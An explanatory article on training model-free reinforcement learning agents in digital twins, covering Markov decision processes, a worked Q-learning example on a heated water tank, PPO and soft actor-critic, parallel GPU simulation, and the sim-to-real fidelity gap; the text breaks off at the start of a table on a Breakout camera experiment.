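# Training model-free reinforcement learning agents in a digital twin

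## Reinforcement learning, simulators and digital twins

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. A digital twin is a computer model of one particular physical system, such as a robot arm, a power station or a mobile phone network. Engineers can train an agent in the twin and then use it to control the real system. This is attractive when training on the real system would be slow, expensive or dangerous. However, no model matches its system exactly, so an agent can learn behaviour that works in the twin but fails on the real system.

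*AI Simulation by Digital Twins* (Liu and David, 2025) surveys 22 studies that used digital twins to train AI systems, 18 of which relied on reinforcement learning. Half of the 22 dealt with communication networks, mostly wireless ones, and six dealt with robots and autonomous vehicles. The rest covered manufacturing, energy, agriculture and cities.

### The learning problem

Suppose a factory has to keep a tank of water at 60 °C while it draws hot water off and cold water flows in. Once a minute, the agent sets the power of an electric heater.

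The *state* is everything about the tank that affects what happens next: the water temperature, the steel wall temperature, the inflow rate, and the thickness of the limescale on the heating element. The *observation* is the part of the state that the agent receives, here a thermometer reading that is slightly noisy and a few seconds late. The *action* is the power setting. The *reward* is a number the agent receives after each action, and engineers choose its formula. Suppose they subtract one point for each degree between the water temperature and 60 °C, and a tenth of a point for each kilowatt the heater draws. With the water at 57 °C and the heater at 10 kW, the reward for that minute is −3 − 1 = −4.

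The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to pick an action from what it observes. A thermostat follows a very simple policy, such as heating at full power below 60 °C and switching off above it. In current work, the policy is usually a neural network that takes in the latest observations and outputs an action or a probability for each possible action.

An agent that cared only about the current minute might never heat at all, since the electricity costs points now and the warmth arrives later. Its target is therefore the *return*, the sum of rewards over time, with a smaller weight on later ones:

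Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action at step t, and the *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts. At γ = 0.99, with one step a minute, a reward an hour later counts for about 55 per cent as much as an immediate one, and a reward four hours later for about 9 per cent. A discount factor below 1 also keeps the sum finite on a task like this, which has no natural end.

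The standard mathematical description of such a problem is the *Markov decision process*. It consists of the states, the actions, the rewards and a function p(s′, r | s, a), the probability that the system moves to state s′ and yields reward r when the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that once the current state and action are known, the earlier history adds nothing to the prediction. Whether this holds depends on what the state includes. Water temperature alone is not enough, because water at 57 °C behaves differently in a hot tank than in a cold one, and the last half hour of readings would help to tell the two apart. Including the wall temperature and the other hidden quantities in the state makes the history redundant.

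The agent cannot observe that full state with its one thermometer. In such partially observable problems, the agent acts from its history of observations and actions (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Safe World Models*). In practice, engineers feed the policy several past readings or use a network with memory.

In reinforcement learning, the environment includes everything the agent cannot change at will. For a heated water tank, the agent is only the program that chooses the action, while the heater, thermometer and wiring belong to the environment. A simulator of the tank must therefore reproduce the thermometer's delay and the heater's slow response as well as the behaviour of the water.

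### Model-free and model-based agents

In reinforcement learning, a model is anything that predicts how the environment will respond to an action. A model-based agent uses one to choose its actions. Before it sets the heater, it might predict the next thirty minutes at 5, 10 and 15 kW and compare the returns.

A model-free agent learns a policy without predicting which states its actions will lead to. Often it also learns a value function, which estimates the return to expect in a given situation. It adjusts these using the rewards it receives. The value function reduces expected future rewards to one number, which doesn't show, for example, what the temperature will be in ten minutes. If the agent has a value for each action in each state, it can choose the action with the highest value. To choose actions from state values alone, it would need a model to work out which state each action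 leads to.

An agent that trains in a digital twin can be model-free even though the twin is a detailed model of the tank, perhaps with thousands of lines of thermodynamics. This is because the twin takes the place of the tank and is not part of the agent. The agent outputs a power setting and receives a temperature and a reward. It has no access to the twin's equations and does not run the twin forward to compare options before it acts. Engineers can replace the twin with the real tank without changing the learning rule.

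Training a model-free agent in a digital twin can be considered planning, depending on where one draws the boundary between agent and model. A common definition of planning covers any computation that takes a model and produces or improves a policy, and the twin and the learner together do that. The location of the model still has practical consequences. The agent has no model of its own to correct when a measurement is surprising, so engineers, or software around the twin, have to correct the twin instead.

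Model-free training also requires less of the digital twin, which only has to generate samples, each consisting of one possible next state and reward. Dynamic programming, the classical way to compute an optimal policy, needs the probability of every outcome of every action. For a complicated machine, it is often easy to write a program that draws plausible outcomes but infeasible to specify their probabilities.

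### Simulators, twins and world models

A simulator is a program that computes the next state, observation and reward from the current state and an action. It need not represent any machine that exists. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (Liu and David, 2026) describes CARLA, an open-source simulator in which researchers train driving policies. Its designers made vehicles, buildings and road layouts for it at realistic scales, but CARLA does not represent any particular car or street.

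*Digital Twin in manufacturing* (Kritzinger and Karner, 2018) distinguishes three levels of integration by how data pass between a program and the machine it represents. With a *digital model*, people carry the data in both directions. For example, an engineer measures a tank's heat loss, types it in, and later adjusts the real heater by hand based on the simulation. With a *digital shadow*, sensor data flow into the program automatically, but people still carry its results back. With a *digital twin*, data flow automatically both ways, so the program can also send commands to the heater. The US National Academies' *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024) gives a similarly demanding definition, in which data from the physical system update the twin over time, the twin can predict and inform decisions, and two-way interaction is central.

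A *world model* is a predictive model learned from data, usually one that the agent itself holds and uses.

| Term | Who holds the model | Data from machine to model | Data from model to machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Engineers | None needed | None needed |
| Digital model | Engineers | By hand | By hand |
| Digital shadow | Engineers | Automatic | By hand |
| Digital twin (strict sense) | Engineers | Automatic | Automatic |
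| World model | Usually the agent | The agent's experience | Through the agent's actions or its policy |

Zheng, Niyato and colleagues (2026), in *From Digital Twins to World Models*, describe the twin as a replica of a whole system and the world model as a part of the agent that keeps only what matters for its decisions. They also contrast twins built on physical laws with world models learned from data, but this distinction is less reliable. Wang and colleagues point out that a simulator may contain learned components, and that a learned simulator can count as a world model if it serves to predict the consequences of decisions. In five of the 22 studies in Liu and David's survey, the formalism behind the simulator was unclear, in some cases because a neural network encoded it. A better test is whether the model is part of the agent. A neural network that engineers fit to the tank and run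 as a training environment is a twin, but the same network would be a world model if it were inside an agent that consulted it before each action.

A trained policy does not always show whether it came from a learned world model or a digital twin. Some agents learn a world model, generate experience with it and train a policy on that experience; Dyna is an early example. Wang and colleagues note that the resulting policy may never use the model again once deployed, though it can retain the model's biases. The same is true of a policy trained in a digital twin.

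Many papers call any simulator a "digital twin". Kritzinger and Karner found no common understanding of the term across disciplines, and in manufacturing they found little literature on full twins and more on digital models and shadows. Genuine twins were more common in Liu and David's newer sample, where 19 of the 22 studies used one by their classification, and 16 of those twins were fully autonomous. The sample may overstate how common genuine twins are, since a quality check had already removed 16 of 38 candidate papers. Nine of the 22 studies also never updated the simulator, including seven of the 19 that used genuine twins. A twin that is never updated can still receive live data. For example, a twin of the tank might read the current temperature every second but still assume after two years that the heating element is clean.

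For training, a close fit between simulator and machine matters more than the ability to send commands back to the machine automatically, because people can install a finished policy by hand. Below, "digital twin" or "twin" therefore means a simulator that engineers have fitted to one particular physical system. A twin in the strict sense also stays up to date with data from that system.

### Why engineers train in simulation

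Learning by trial and error takes a lot of experience. The agent isn't told the right power setting, so it has to try many, including bad ones. In a noisy system, it has to try each one many times before the average result is reliable. The typical error of that average shrinks with the square root of the number of independent trials, so halving the error takes four times as many trials. In blackjack, for example, the player faces only 200 distinct situations, but just evaluating one fixed policy, before searching for a better one, takes about 500,000 simulated games to get all the estimated values close to right. After 10,000 games, the estimates for the rarer situations are still rough.

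An agent training on a physical system can gather experience only in real time. If the tank agent needed a million decisions, at one a minute, training would take 694 days. With a simulator that computed each simulated minute in a millisecond, it would take 17 minutes. These figures are invented to illustrate the difference in scale. The simulator can also start a run from any state the engineers choose, including rare ones, whereas the real tank has to cool down before a new run.

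Two years of erratic switching would also wear out the heater's relays and coat the element with scale, so the heater would behave differently by the end of training. Exploration also leads to actions no operator would choose, such as full power on a nearly empty tank. A simulator can simply be restarted after such an action. Liu and David give much the same reasons for using simulated data in general, noting that measurements on real systems can be expensive, slow and hazardous.

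Even years of a factory's operating records are of limited use for training an agent, because they show what happened under the old controller and contain little evidence about settings it never tried. *Artificial Intelligence and Modeling & Simulation* (2026), an overview, points out that reinforcement learning needs more than a supply of data, because the agent learns by taking actions in sequence and receiving feedback on them.

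In Liu and David's survey, reinforcement learning agents made frequent, short queries to the digital twin for small amounts of simulated data, while other deep learning systems often made a single query and received one large data set.

A detailed simulation of a fluid or of parts in contact can take longer to run than the real process. Liu and David cite a manufacturing study by Xia and colleagues, who dealt with a slow simulation by upgrading their computers and lowering the simulation's resolution. Lowering the resolution gives the agent more practice per hour, but the simulation represents the machine less precisely.

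## How an agent is trained inside a digital twin

### The training loop

An agent trains in a digital twin by repeating a short cycle, often many millions of times. The training software sets the twin to a starting state and passes the agent an observation. The agent chooses an action, the twin computes what happens next, and the reward formula scores the result. From time to time, the learning algorithm uses the accumulated records to update the agent's policy.

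```
start with a random policy
repeat until the policy stops improving:
    reset the twin to a starting state
    read the first observation
    repeat until the run ends:
        choose an action with the current policy
        advance the twin by one time step
        compute the reward
        read the next observation
        store (observation, action, reward, next observation)
        at set intervals, update the policy from the stored records
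```

Each pass through the outer loop is one rollout. *Isaac Lab* (2025) describes a robot simulation framework in which, at each time step, the program first turns the agent's action into motor commands. It then advances the physics, checks whether the run has ended, computes the reward, resets the robot if necessary and computes the next observation. Physics usually needs shorter time steps than decisions do. In the humanoid simulations of *BiGym 2.0* (2026), the robot makes 50 decisions a second, and the program computes 20 one-millisecond physics steps for each decision.

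Isaac Lab also distinguishes between runs that end because the robot falls over and runs that end because they reach a time limit. After a fall there is no later reward to count, but a robot stopped by the time limit could have kept collecting reward. A learning rule that treated the time limit as a fall would therefore underestimate how well the robot was doing.

### Q-learning on a two-state tank

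The heated water tank problem is small enough to solve by hand if the tank has only two states, cold and warm, and the heater has only two settings, heat and off. In the twin, heating always leads to a warm tank. With the heater off, a cold tank stays cold, while a warm tank stays warm with probability 0.9 and otherwise turns cold. The reward is 1 if the next state is warm and 0 otherwise, minus 0.4 if the heater is on. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

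Q-learning, a model-free method that Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, keeps a table with one number for each pair of state and action. The number Q(s, a) estimates the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, the algorithm changes one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in that state. The bracket is the difference between a new estimate of the return, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), and the old one. The learning rate η sets how far the entry moves towards the new estimate.

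Suppose all four entries start at zero and η is 0.5. The tank is cold, and the agent heats. The tank turns warm, and the reward is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6:

Q(cold, heat) = 0 + 0.5 × (0.6 + 0.9 × 0 − 0) = 0.3

In the next minute the agent leaves the heater off, and the tank happens to turn cold, so the reward is 0. The best entry for a cold tank is now 0.3:

Q(warm, off) = 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0.3 − 0) = 0.135

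The entry rose although the agent earned nothing that minute, because the tank ended up in a state with a higher estimate than before. Such updates spread information about later rewards back to earlier decisions. The agent also has to keep trying actions that look worse, or it would never correct an estimate that is too low. A common rule is to choose a random action in, say, a tenth of steps and the best-looking action in the rest.

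With enough updates and a shrinking learning rate, the entries settle at these values:

| State | Heat | Off |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | 8.48 | 7.63 |
| Warm | 8.48 | 8.75 |

The policy is therefore to heat when the tank is cold and switch off when it is warm. One can check the result without any learning, since the values V of the two states under this policy must satisfy two equations:

V(cold) = 0.6 + 0.9 V(warm)

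V(warm) = 0.9 × [1 + 0.9 V(warm)] + 0.1 × [0 + 0.9 V(cold)]

Their solution is 8.75 for a warm tank and 8.48 for a cold one. Heating all the time would earn 0.6 a minute, for a return of only 6.

The agent learns these values from the twin's samples alone. In *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods*, a chapter of their reinforcement learning textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto explain that Q-learning on samples from a model converges to the optimal policy for that model. As with a real system, convergence requires that the agent keep trying every action in every state and that the learning rate shrink at a suitable pace.

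The guarantee applies only to the model. An error in the model does no harm if the best actions stay the same, so Sutton and Barto slightly overstate the problem when they write that an incorrect model leads to a suboptimal policy. But if the real tank lost heat much faster than the twin, it would need heating even when warm, and the agent could not learn this from more training in the twin.

### Proximal policy optimization

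A robot with 29 joints has too many possible states and actions for a table with an entry for each, so engineers use neural networks instead. The usual way to train them in simulation is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues published in 2017. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveyed 113 learning methods for robot hands and found that 60 learned from a reward and that 49 papers named PPO as their algorithm.

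PPO trains two networks. The policy network outputs a probability for each action, and the value network estimates the return V(s) to expect from a state. Training alternates between collecting data and updating the networks:

1. The current policy runs in the twin for a fixed number of steps. The software records the observations, actions and rewards, and the probability that the policy gave to each action it took.
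2. For each action, the algorithm estimates the *advantage* A, which is how much better the action turned out than the value network expected. The simplest estimate is r + γV(s′) − V(s). Suppose the value network currently gives 5 for a cold tank and 6 for a warm one. Heating a cold tank then has an advantage of 0.6 + 0.9 × 6 − 5 = 1. In practice, PPO usually combines estimates that look ahead over different numbers of steps.
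3. The algorithm raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers that of actions with a negative one. It also trains the value network on the returns that the policy actually obtained.
4. After a few passes over the data, the algorithm discards them and the new policy collects more.

Large changes to the policy are risky, because the advantages describe what happened under the old one. PPO therefore maximizes the average of this quantity:

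min[ ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ]

The ratio ρ is the probability of the action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and ε is often 0.2. With that value, if the old policy heated a cold tank half the time and heating has a positive advantage, the objective grows until the probability of heating reaches 0.6. Above 0.6 the objective stays flat, so raising the probability further doesn't increase it until the algorithm has new data.

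PPO is an *on-policy* method, meaning it learns from data that the current policy or a very recent version of it collected. It needs a lot of this data, which matters little if the twin runs fast.

### Soft actor-critic and the replay buffer

Soft actor-critic (SAC) is an *off-policy* method, meaning it can also learn from data collected by much older policies. It stores each step as a record (s, a, r, s′) in a *replay buffer* and repeatedly draws random batches from it. Old records remain useful because each one shows how the twin responded to an action, and that response does not depend on which policy chose the action.

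Suppose the heater can now run at any power from 0 to 15 kW. Q-learning would have to search a continuous range of settings for the maximum at every update. SAC instead trains a policy network (the actor) to propose good actions, along with two networks (the critics) that estimate Q(s, a). For each record, the algorithm draws an action a′ from the current policy at s′ and computes a target for the critics, as Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *FlashSAC*, set out:

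y = r + γ [ min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′)) − α log π(a′ | s′) ]

It then adjusts both critics to reduce the squared difference between Q(s, a) and y. The target resembles the one in Q-learning, with two additions. The first is the term −α log π(a′ | s′), which is larger for actions that the policy rarely takes and so gives the agent a bonus, scaled by α, for continuing to explore. The second is the use of the lower of two estimates, which protects against overestimates that would otherwise lead the policy to favor overrated actions and spread to the estimates for other states. The critics in the target are slowly updated copies, which keeps the target from changing abruptly after every update.

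The algorithm uses the critics' estimates, Q₁ and Q₂, to update the actor's policy. It minimizes α log π(a | s) − min(Q₁(s, a), Q₂(s, a)), which favours actions with high estimated returns while keeping some randomness.

SAC was designed for scarce data, so different choices work best in a fast twin, which produces plenty of it. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *WarpSAC* that a single critic was enough for robot manipulation when thousands of simulations supplied the data. Limiting the size of the network weights helped when data were scarce but hurt performance when data were plentiful. Drawing recent records more often than old ones helped in both cases. For humanoid robots, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) reported in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* that averaging the two critics' estimates worked better than taking the minimum.

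FlashSAC, Kim and colleagues' version of SAC, collects data from 1,024 simulations at once and keeps up to 10 million records. It makes only two updates, each on a batch of 2,048 records, for every 1,024 new records. They compared it with PPO on 25 simulated tasks and gave PPO four times as many steps and about three times as much computing. FlashSAC was slightly better on the 15 simpler tasks, which used grippers and four-legged robots, and clearly better on the 10 tasks with humanoids and robot hands.

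The likely reason is that the data in the replay buffer is more varied. For a robot hand turning a cube, Kim and colleagues compared a million records from the buffer with a million that the finished policy collected. The buffer records covered a much wider range of finger movements and cube positions.

### What the agent does not know

The Q-learning update contains a state, an action, a reward, a next state, the current estimates and two constants. PPO also uses the probabilities of actions, and SAC uses a second critic and a bonus for randomness. None of these terms identifies the source of the data, so the updates would be identical if a real water tank and its digital twin returned the same observations and rewards.

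A model-free learning rule has no setting that gives simulated data less weight than real data or makes the agent more careful with it. Simulated and real data may still differ. For example, a real thermometer may be noisier than the simulated one, and a policy will respond to the readings it gets. Policies with memory can even use such differences to infer how the system they are controlling behaves.

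The same holds for a replay buffer. If engineers correct an error in the twin halfway through training, SAC will keep learning from records of the uncorrected twin until new ones replace them or the engineers clear the buffer.

Some agents do keep track of whether their experience is real or simulated. Sutton's 1990 conference paper, *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, describes one, Dyna, which practises in its learned world model between real steps. At the start of each loop, Dyna decides whether the next experience will be real or hypothetical. The world supplies the next state and reward for a real experience, and the world model supplies them for a hypothetical one. Dyna then updates its value estimates and policy in the same way for both.

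Dyna needs the label that marks experience as real or simulated only when it updates its world model, because it uses only real experience for that step. If it also used simulated experience, the model would learn from its own predictions, and the agent would treat the model's errors as evidence. A model-free agent trained in a digital twin has no world model to update, so its algorithm doesn't need the label.

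Dyna learned much faster when it practiced with hypothetical steps in the model than when it didn't. In a maze of 6 by 9 squares, with 100 hypothetical steps for each real one, it had usually found the shortest route by its fourth trip.

Dyna also kept acting in the real maze, so it could detect changes there. When Sutton blocked the short route after 1,000 steps and opened a longer one, the two versions of Dyna that used Q-learning found the new route after about 800 more steps. A version with a separate policy and value function collected almost no further reward. In another test, he opened a shortcut and left the old route intact. Only a version with a bonus for actions it had not tried for a long time found the shortcut, since the others got no bonus for exploring.

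An agent that trains only in a twin could make neither discovery until somebody changed the twin.

### Starting anywhere and changing the physics

The learning rule treats experience from the twin and the real system alike, but the twin can provide training that the real system can't. *Model-Based RL*, a set of lecture slides from McGill University, lists free choice of the starting state as one benefit of a simulator. This choice helps to meet the condition that the agent tries every action in every state.

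On long tasks, the agent can practise a late stage without first completing the earlier ones. In *Humanoid Horizon* (2026), a simulated humanoid learns to move objects in several stages, which run independently and in parallel. Success averaged 87.6 per cent across the separate stages during training, but 80.4 per cent when the robot had to complete the whole task without interruption. A robot that practises stages separately has to be tested on the complete sequence, because an early mistake can make later stages fail.

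Engineers can also make the physics easier at first. Abuelsamen describes ManipTrans, a method for training robot hands that begins with no gravity and high friction, so that objects are hard to drop, and gradually returns both to normal. Another method, DexMachina, attaches virtual springs to an object. The springs move the object at first, then weaken until the hand has to do the task alone. Kim and colleagues used a milder version for a walking humanoid, in which the software raised simulated stairs from 0 to 23 centimetres as the robot improved.

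### Training with information no sensor reports

A twin computes every quantity in its state, including many that the real system's sensors can't measure, which researchers call *privileged information*. For a robot hand, these include the object's exact position and speed, its mass and friction, and the contact forces. For the water tank, they include the thickness of the limescale. A policy that needed these inputs wouldn't work on the real system, but there are three ways to use them only during training.

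The simplest way to use information that the policy cannot observe is to put it in the reward, because a finished policy can run without rewards. For a water tank, the reward can depend on the true water temperature, even though the policy receives only a late and noisy reading. Some useful quantities exist only in a simulator. Abuelsamen notes that NVIDIA's software for simulated assembly tasks measures how deeply two parts overlap and reduces the reward as the overlap approaches a millimetre. Real solid parts cannot overlap, but simulated ones do because the program solves the contact equations only approximately.

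Engineers can also give privileged information to the critic, or value network, which is used only during training. When Kim and colleagues trained a humanoid to walk without cameras, they gave the critic, but not the policy, data on the feet's contact with the ground and a height map of the terrain. With this information, the critic can estimate more accurately whether a good result came from the action or from easy terrain.

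The most elaborate approach trains two policies. A *teacher* learns by reinforcement learning with privileged information. A *student* then learns to imitate the teacher from camera images or other observations that the real robot will have. In the version that *Isaac Lab* describes, the student controls the simulated robot and the teacher supplies the action it would take in each situation, so the student gets corrections in situations that its own mistakes lead to. Of the 113 methods in Abuelsamen's survey, 23 trained a student this way.

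The student cannot copy decisions that depend on information it cannot infer. If the teacher heats more when the limescale is thick, a student that receives one temperature reading at a time can only learn a compromise heating level. *Isaac Lab* notes that this can reduce performance, especially when the robot's hand or another object blocks the camera's view. Some researchers therefore train policies on images from the start, which is slower because the program has to render an image for each step.

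### Thousands of copies and the speed of training

Software can also run many copies of a twin at once, each in a different state, with one policy choosing the actions for all of them. Among the 32 papers in Abuelsamen's survey that reported the number of copies, the median was 8,192 and the maximum was 64,000. Graphics processors (GPUs) suit this work because they do the same calculation on many sets of numbers at once. OpenAI took 30 hours to train a robot hand to turn a cube, using 6,144 processor cores and eight GPUs. Researchers using Isaac Gym, an early GPU simulator, reproduced the result in under an hour on one GPU.

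With so many copies, the calculations in some will go wrong. *Alloy* (Gupta and Rohilla, 2026) presents an engine that checks each copy for impossible speeds, sudden jumps in energy and objects that have sunk into each other. The engine freezes any copy that fails a check and lets the rest continue, so engineers can tell physics failures from policy failures.

The benefit of running more copies depends on the physics. In *CRESSim-Neo* (2026), an engine for surgical robotics, one GPU computed 2.03 million steps a second for a pole balancing on a cart, using 8,192 copies. For pushing a soft object, it computed only 8,860 steps a second, and speed levelled off at about 512 copies. These figures exclude the time for learning. *Isaac Lab* includes it and reports more than 1.6 million steps a second for a robot arm opening a drawer and more than 900,000 for a robot hand lifting an object, both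 on eight GPUs. Abuelsamen warns against ranking simulators by such figures, because some count only the physics and others include learning or camera images.

The learning algorithm also affects how well the hardware is used. Under PPO, the simulation has to wait for each new policy before it collects more data, whereas a replay buffer lets simulation and learning run at the same time. *UniLab* (Jia, Cao and colleagues, 2026) runs the physics on the CPU instead of the GPU, which handles only the learning. Training with PPO took about as long as before, at 109 minutes instead of 111 to 120. With FastSAC, a fast version of SAC, the time to train a humanoid to walk fell from 18.3 to 3.0 minutes.

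These are some recent training times:

| Simulated task | Method | Hardware | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid walking | FastSAC | One GPU, one main processor | 3.0 minutes | Jia and colleagues |
| Four-legged robot walking on flat ground | PPO | One GPU | 4.1 minutes | Gupta and Rohilla |
| Humanoid walking on rough ground, with pushes | FastSAC or FastTD3 | One GPU | 15 minutes | Seo and colleagues |
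| Humanoid walking on flat ground | FlashSAC | One GPU | About 20 minutes (PPO: about 3 hours) | Kim and colleagues |
| Robot pouring water from a cup | PPO | One GPU | About 70 minutes | Gupta and Rohilla |
| Humanoid climbing stairs | FlashSAC | One GPU | About 4 hours (PPO: nearly 20 hours) | Kim and colleagues |
| Robot hand moving an object to a set position and angle | Eight parallel training runs | 8 to 16 GPUs | About 16 hours | *Isaac Lab* |

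FastTD3 is another off-policy method with a replay buffer. The table shows only the rough scale because the groups used different GPUs and each decided for itself when a policy was good enough. The 4.1 minutes exclude one-time software preparation, which took more than three minutes. The policy trained in that time succeeded in 244 of 256 test runs, all in simulation. The coding agent Claude Opus 5.5 ran the training after reading only the documentation that came with the engine.

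Kim and colleagues trained FlashSAC for 50 million steps on each task. A single physical robot making 50 decisions a second would need more than 11 days to take that many steps. Eight GPUs would need about half a minute at the speed *Isaac Lab* reports for the drawer task.

Some twins are much slower. In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), six copies of a detailed household simulator on one GPU ran at a total of 33 steps a second, barely faster than real time. At that rate, 50 million steps would take more than 17 days. Discarding each batch of data after a few updates, as PPO does, wastes more simulation time when the twin is that slow, so a replay buffer is more useful.

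## The fidelity gap and its cost in performance

The fidelity gap, also called the reality gap or the sim-to-real gap, is the difference between a digital twin and its physical system. How much it reduces performance depends on how the errors affect the agent's choice of actions. A very inaccurate twin can still produce the best possible policy, while a slight blur in a camera image can make a good policy useless.

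### Where a twin departs from its system

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2026) traces the gap to four parts of a robot simulation: dynamics, sensing, actuation and system design.

Errors in the dynamics are errors in how the state changes. Some come from wrong numbers, such as a friction coefficient that is hard to measure, and others from mechanisms the simulator leaves out. Simulators rarely include the battery, for example. A real battery's voltage drops under load and with age, which lowers the motors' maximum torque. A robot that accelerates hard may then move more slowly than it did in training.

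Many simulators model a sensor by adding random noise of a fixed size to a perfect measurement, but real noise depends on the scene. For example, a depth camera becomes less precise with distance and loses data at the edges of objects. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a typical symptom of sensing errors is that the robot carries out a correct plan in the wrong place or at the wrong time.

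Actuation covers everything between the policy's command and the resulting force. Most simulators assume that a motor delivers exactly the requested torque instantly. Real motors lag, gears have play, and the manufacturer's firmware may filter or limit commands in ways that customers cannot inspect. These differences can make movement jerky, late or unstable, especially at high speed.

System design includes the communication links and safety mechanisms around the robot. Simulated messages arrive instantly, but real ones can arrive late or not at all, and many robots slow to a stop if too many messages are lost. If the simulator leaves out these delays, losses and safety stops, the real robot may stop halfway through a task, a situation that training did not cover.

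*Physical AI* adds another source of the gap, the measure of success. If the simulator counts a peg as inserted once it reaches the right depth, the policy may learn an insertion that scores as a success but would not hold in a real fixture. More training does not correct this. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) proves that for REINFORCE, a simple method in the same family as PPO, random errors in the reward average out over many rollouts but a systematic bias generally does not.

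A twin can also be accurate but too narrow if training never includes the objects or starting states that the robot will meet. Each of these problems needs a different remedy, so engineers have to identify the cause before they change anything.

### Formulas for the gap

Aljalbout and colleagues define three quantities:

Dynamics gap = average of D( T_twin(· | s, a), T_real(· | s, a) ) over the states and actions that occur on the real system

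Perception gap = average of D( O_twin(· | s), O_real(· | s) ) over the states that occur on the real system

Performance gap = | J_twin(π) − J_real(π) |

T(· | s, a) is the probability distribution of the next state after action a in state s, and O(· | s) is the distribution of observations in state s. D is any measure of how much two distributions differ. J(π) is the average return of policy π. The first two formulas compare the twin with the real system, and the third compares the results of one policy in both. T includes the effects of actuation errors, because the motors are part of the environment and their errors change the next state.

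The heated tank from the previous section illustrates these formulas. In the twin, a warm tank with the heater off stays warm with probability 0.9. Suppose the real tank loses heat faster, so that this probability is only 0.5, and the twin is otherwise correct.

A common choice for D is the *total variation distance*, the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. It is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 for a warm tank with the heater off and zero for the other three state-action pairs.

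The dynamics gap is an average, so it depends on how the real tank is run while engineers collect the data. The policy learned in the twin heats the tank only when it is cold. Under this policy, the real tank is warm at the start of two thirds of all minutes, so the dynamics gap is 0.4 × 2/3 ≈ 0.27. If an older controller keeps the heater on all the time, the data contain no minutes with the heater off, so the measured gap is zero even though the twin is just as wrong.

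This weakens the recommendation by Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *Toward Trustworthy Digital Twins in AI Agent-based Wireless Network Optimization*, that network operators estimate the gap from data collected under the existing controller. Their reason is that the transition probabilities do not depend on the controller, which is true, but the controller determines which transitions appear in the data.

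Their main argument is more convincing. A twin of a mobile network combines separate models of radio channels, user movement and data traffic, and engineers usually check each one's accuracy. But because the models interact, two twins with the same average accuracy can differ in how well they train an agent. Tao and colleagues therefore compare the whole decision process as the agent experiences it. The comparison also shows where detail is wasted. If a radio map with one-metre resolution gives nearly the same mismatch as one with ten-centimetre resolution, the coarser map is good enough for the task.

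### Performance gap and regret on the heated tank

The learned policy's values on the real tank satisfy the same equations as before, with 0.5 in place of the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1:

V(cold) = 0.6 + 0.9 V(warm)

V(warm) = 0.5 × [1 + 0.9 V(warm)] + 0.5 × [0 + 0.9 V(cold)]

The solution is 5.31 for a warm tank and 5.38 for a cold one. In the twin, the policy earned 8.75 from a warm start, so the performance gap is 8.75 − 5.31 = 3.44.

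Most of that loss is unavoidable, because a tank that cools faster is harder to keep warm. The best policy on the real tank heats all the time and earns 6.00. The learned policy's *regret*, its shortfall from the best policy on the real system, is 6.00 − 5.31 = 0.69.

| Policy | Start | Return in the twin | Return on the real tank | Performance gap | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat when cold, off when warm | Warm | 8.75 | 5.31 | 3.44 | 0.69 |
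| Always heat | Warm | 6.00 | 6.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Never heat | Cold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.00 |

The last row shows that a policy can have a performance gap of zero and still be bad. A cold tank that nobody heats stays cold in the twin and in reality, so the twin predicts the return perfectly, but the policy is the worst in the table. Aljalbout and colleagues define the objective of sim-to-real transfer as minimizing the performance gap. Under that objective, taken literally, never heating a cold tank scores as well as always heating it. A useful objective must also include the return on the real system.

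Training can produce the same problem without such an absurd policy. Suppose the errors were reversed, so that the probability of the tank staying warm was 0.5 in the twin and 0.9 in reality. The agent would learn to heat all the time and would earn 6.00 in both, so engineers would see no difference in return. But the best policy for the real tank would earn 8.75 from a warm start, so the regret would be 2.75.

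A twin can also be quite wrong without causing any regret. When the tank is warm, heating earns 0.6 for certain in that minute, and switching off earns 1 if the tank stays warm, so switching off is better whenever the probability of staying warm is above 0.6. If the real probability were 0.7, the learned policy would still be the best. Its return would be 6.79, so the performance gap would be 1.96 and the regret zero.

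Engineers can estimate the performance gap by running the policy in both the digital twin and the real system, but they can rarely calculate the regret, because that requires knowing the best policy for the real system.

The formula for the performance gap also does not show the gap's direction, which matters for safety. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) considers policies that must keep an expected safety cost below a limit. The gap reduces the safety margin only if the simulator is optimistic, meaning the policy's real cost is higher than its simulated cost.

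### Breakout through a camera

*Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of both quantities for a neural network. The researchers trained agents to play Breakout, an Atari game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against bricks. The agents used a deep Q-network, a version of Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table.

Zhou and colleagues trained one agent for 10 million steps in each of three set-ups. In the first, a simulation, the agent received the exact screen image, and the game paused until it chose an action. In the second, the game still paused, but the agent saw the screen through a camera. In the third, the full physical system, the agent ran on a separate computer, saw the screen through a camera and sent key presses through an emulated keyboard while the game ran at normal speed. Training took 0.3 days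 in simulation and 19.1 days on the full physical system.

On their scale, 0 is random play and 1 is an average human player:

| Test set-up | Agent trained in simulation | Agent trained in the test set-up |
|---|---|---|
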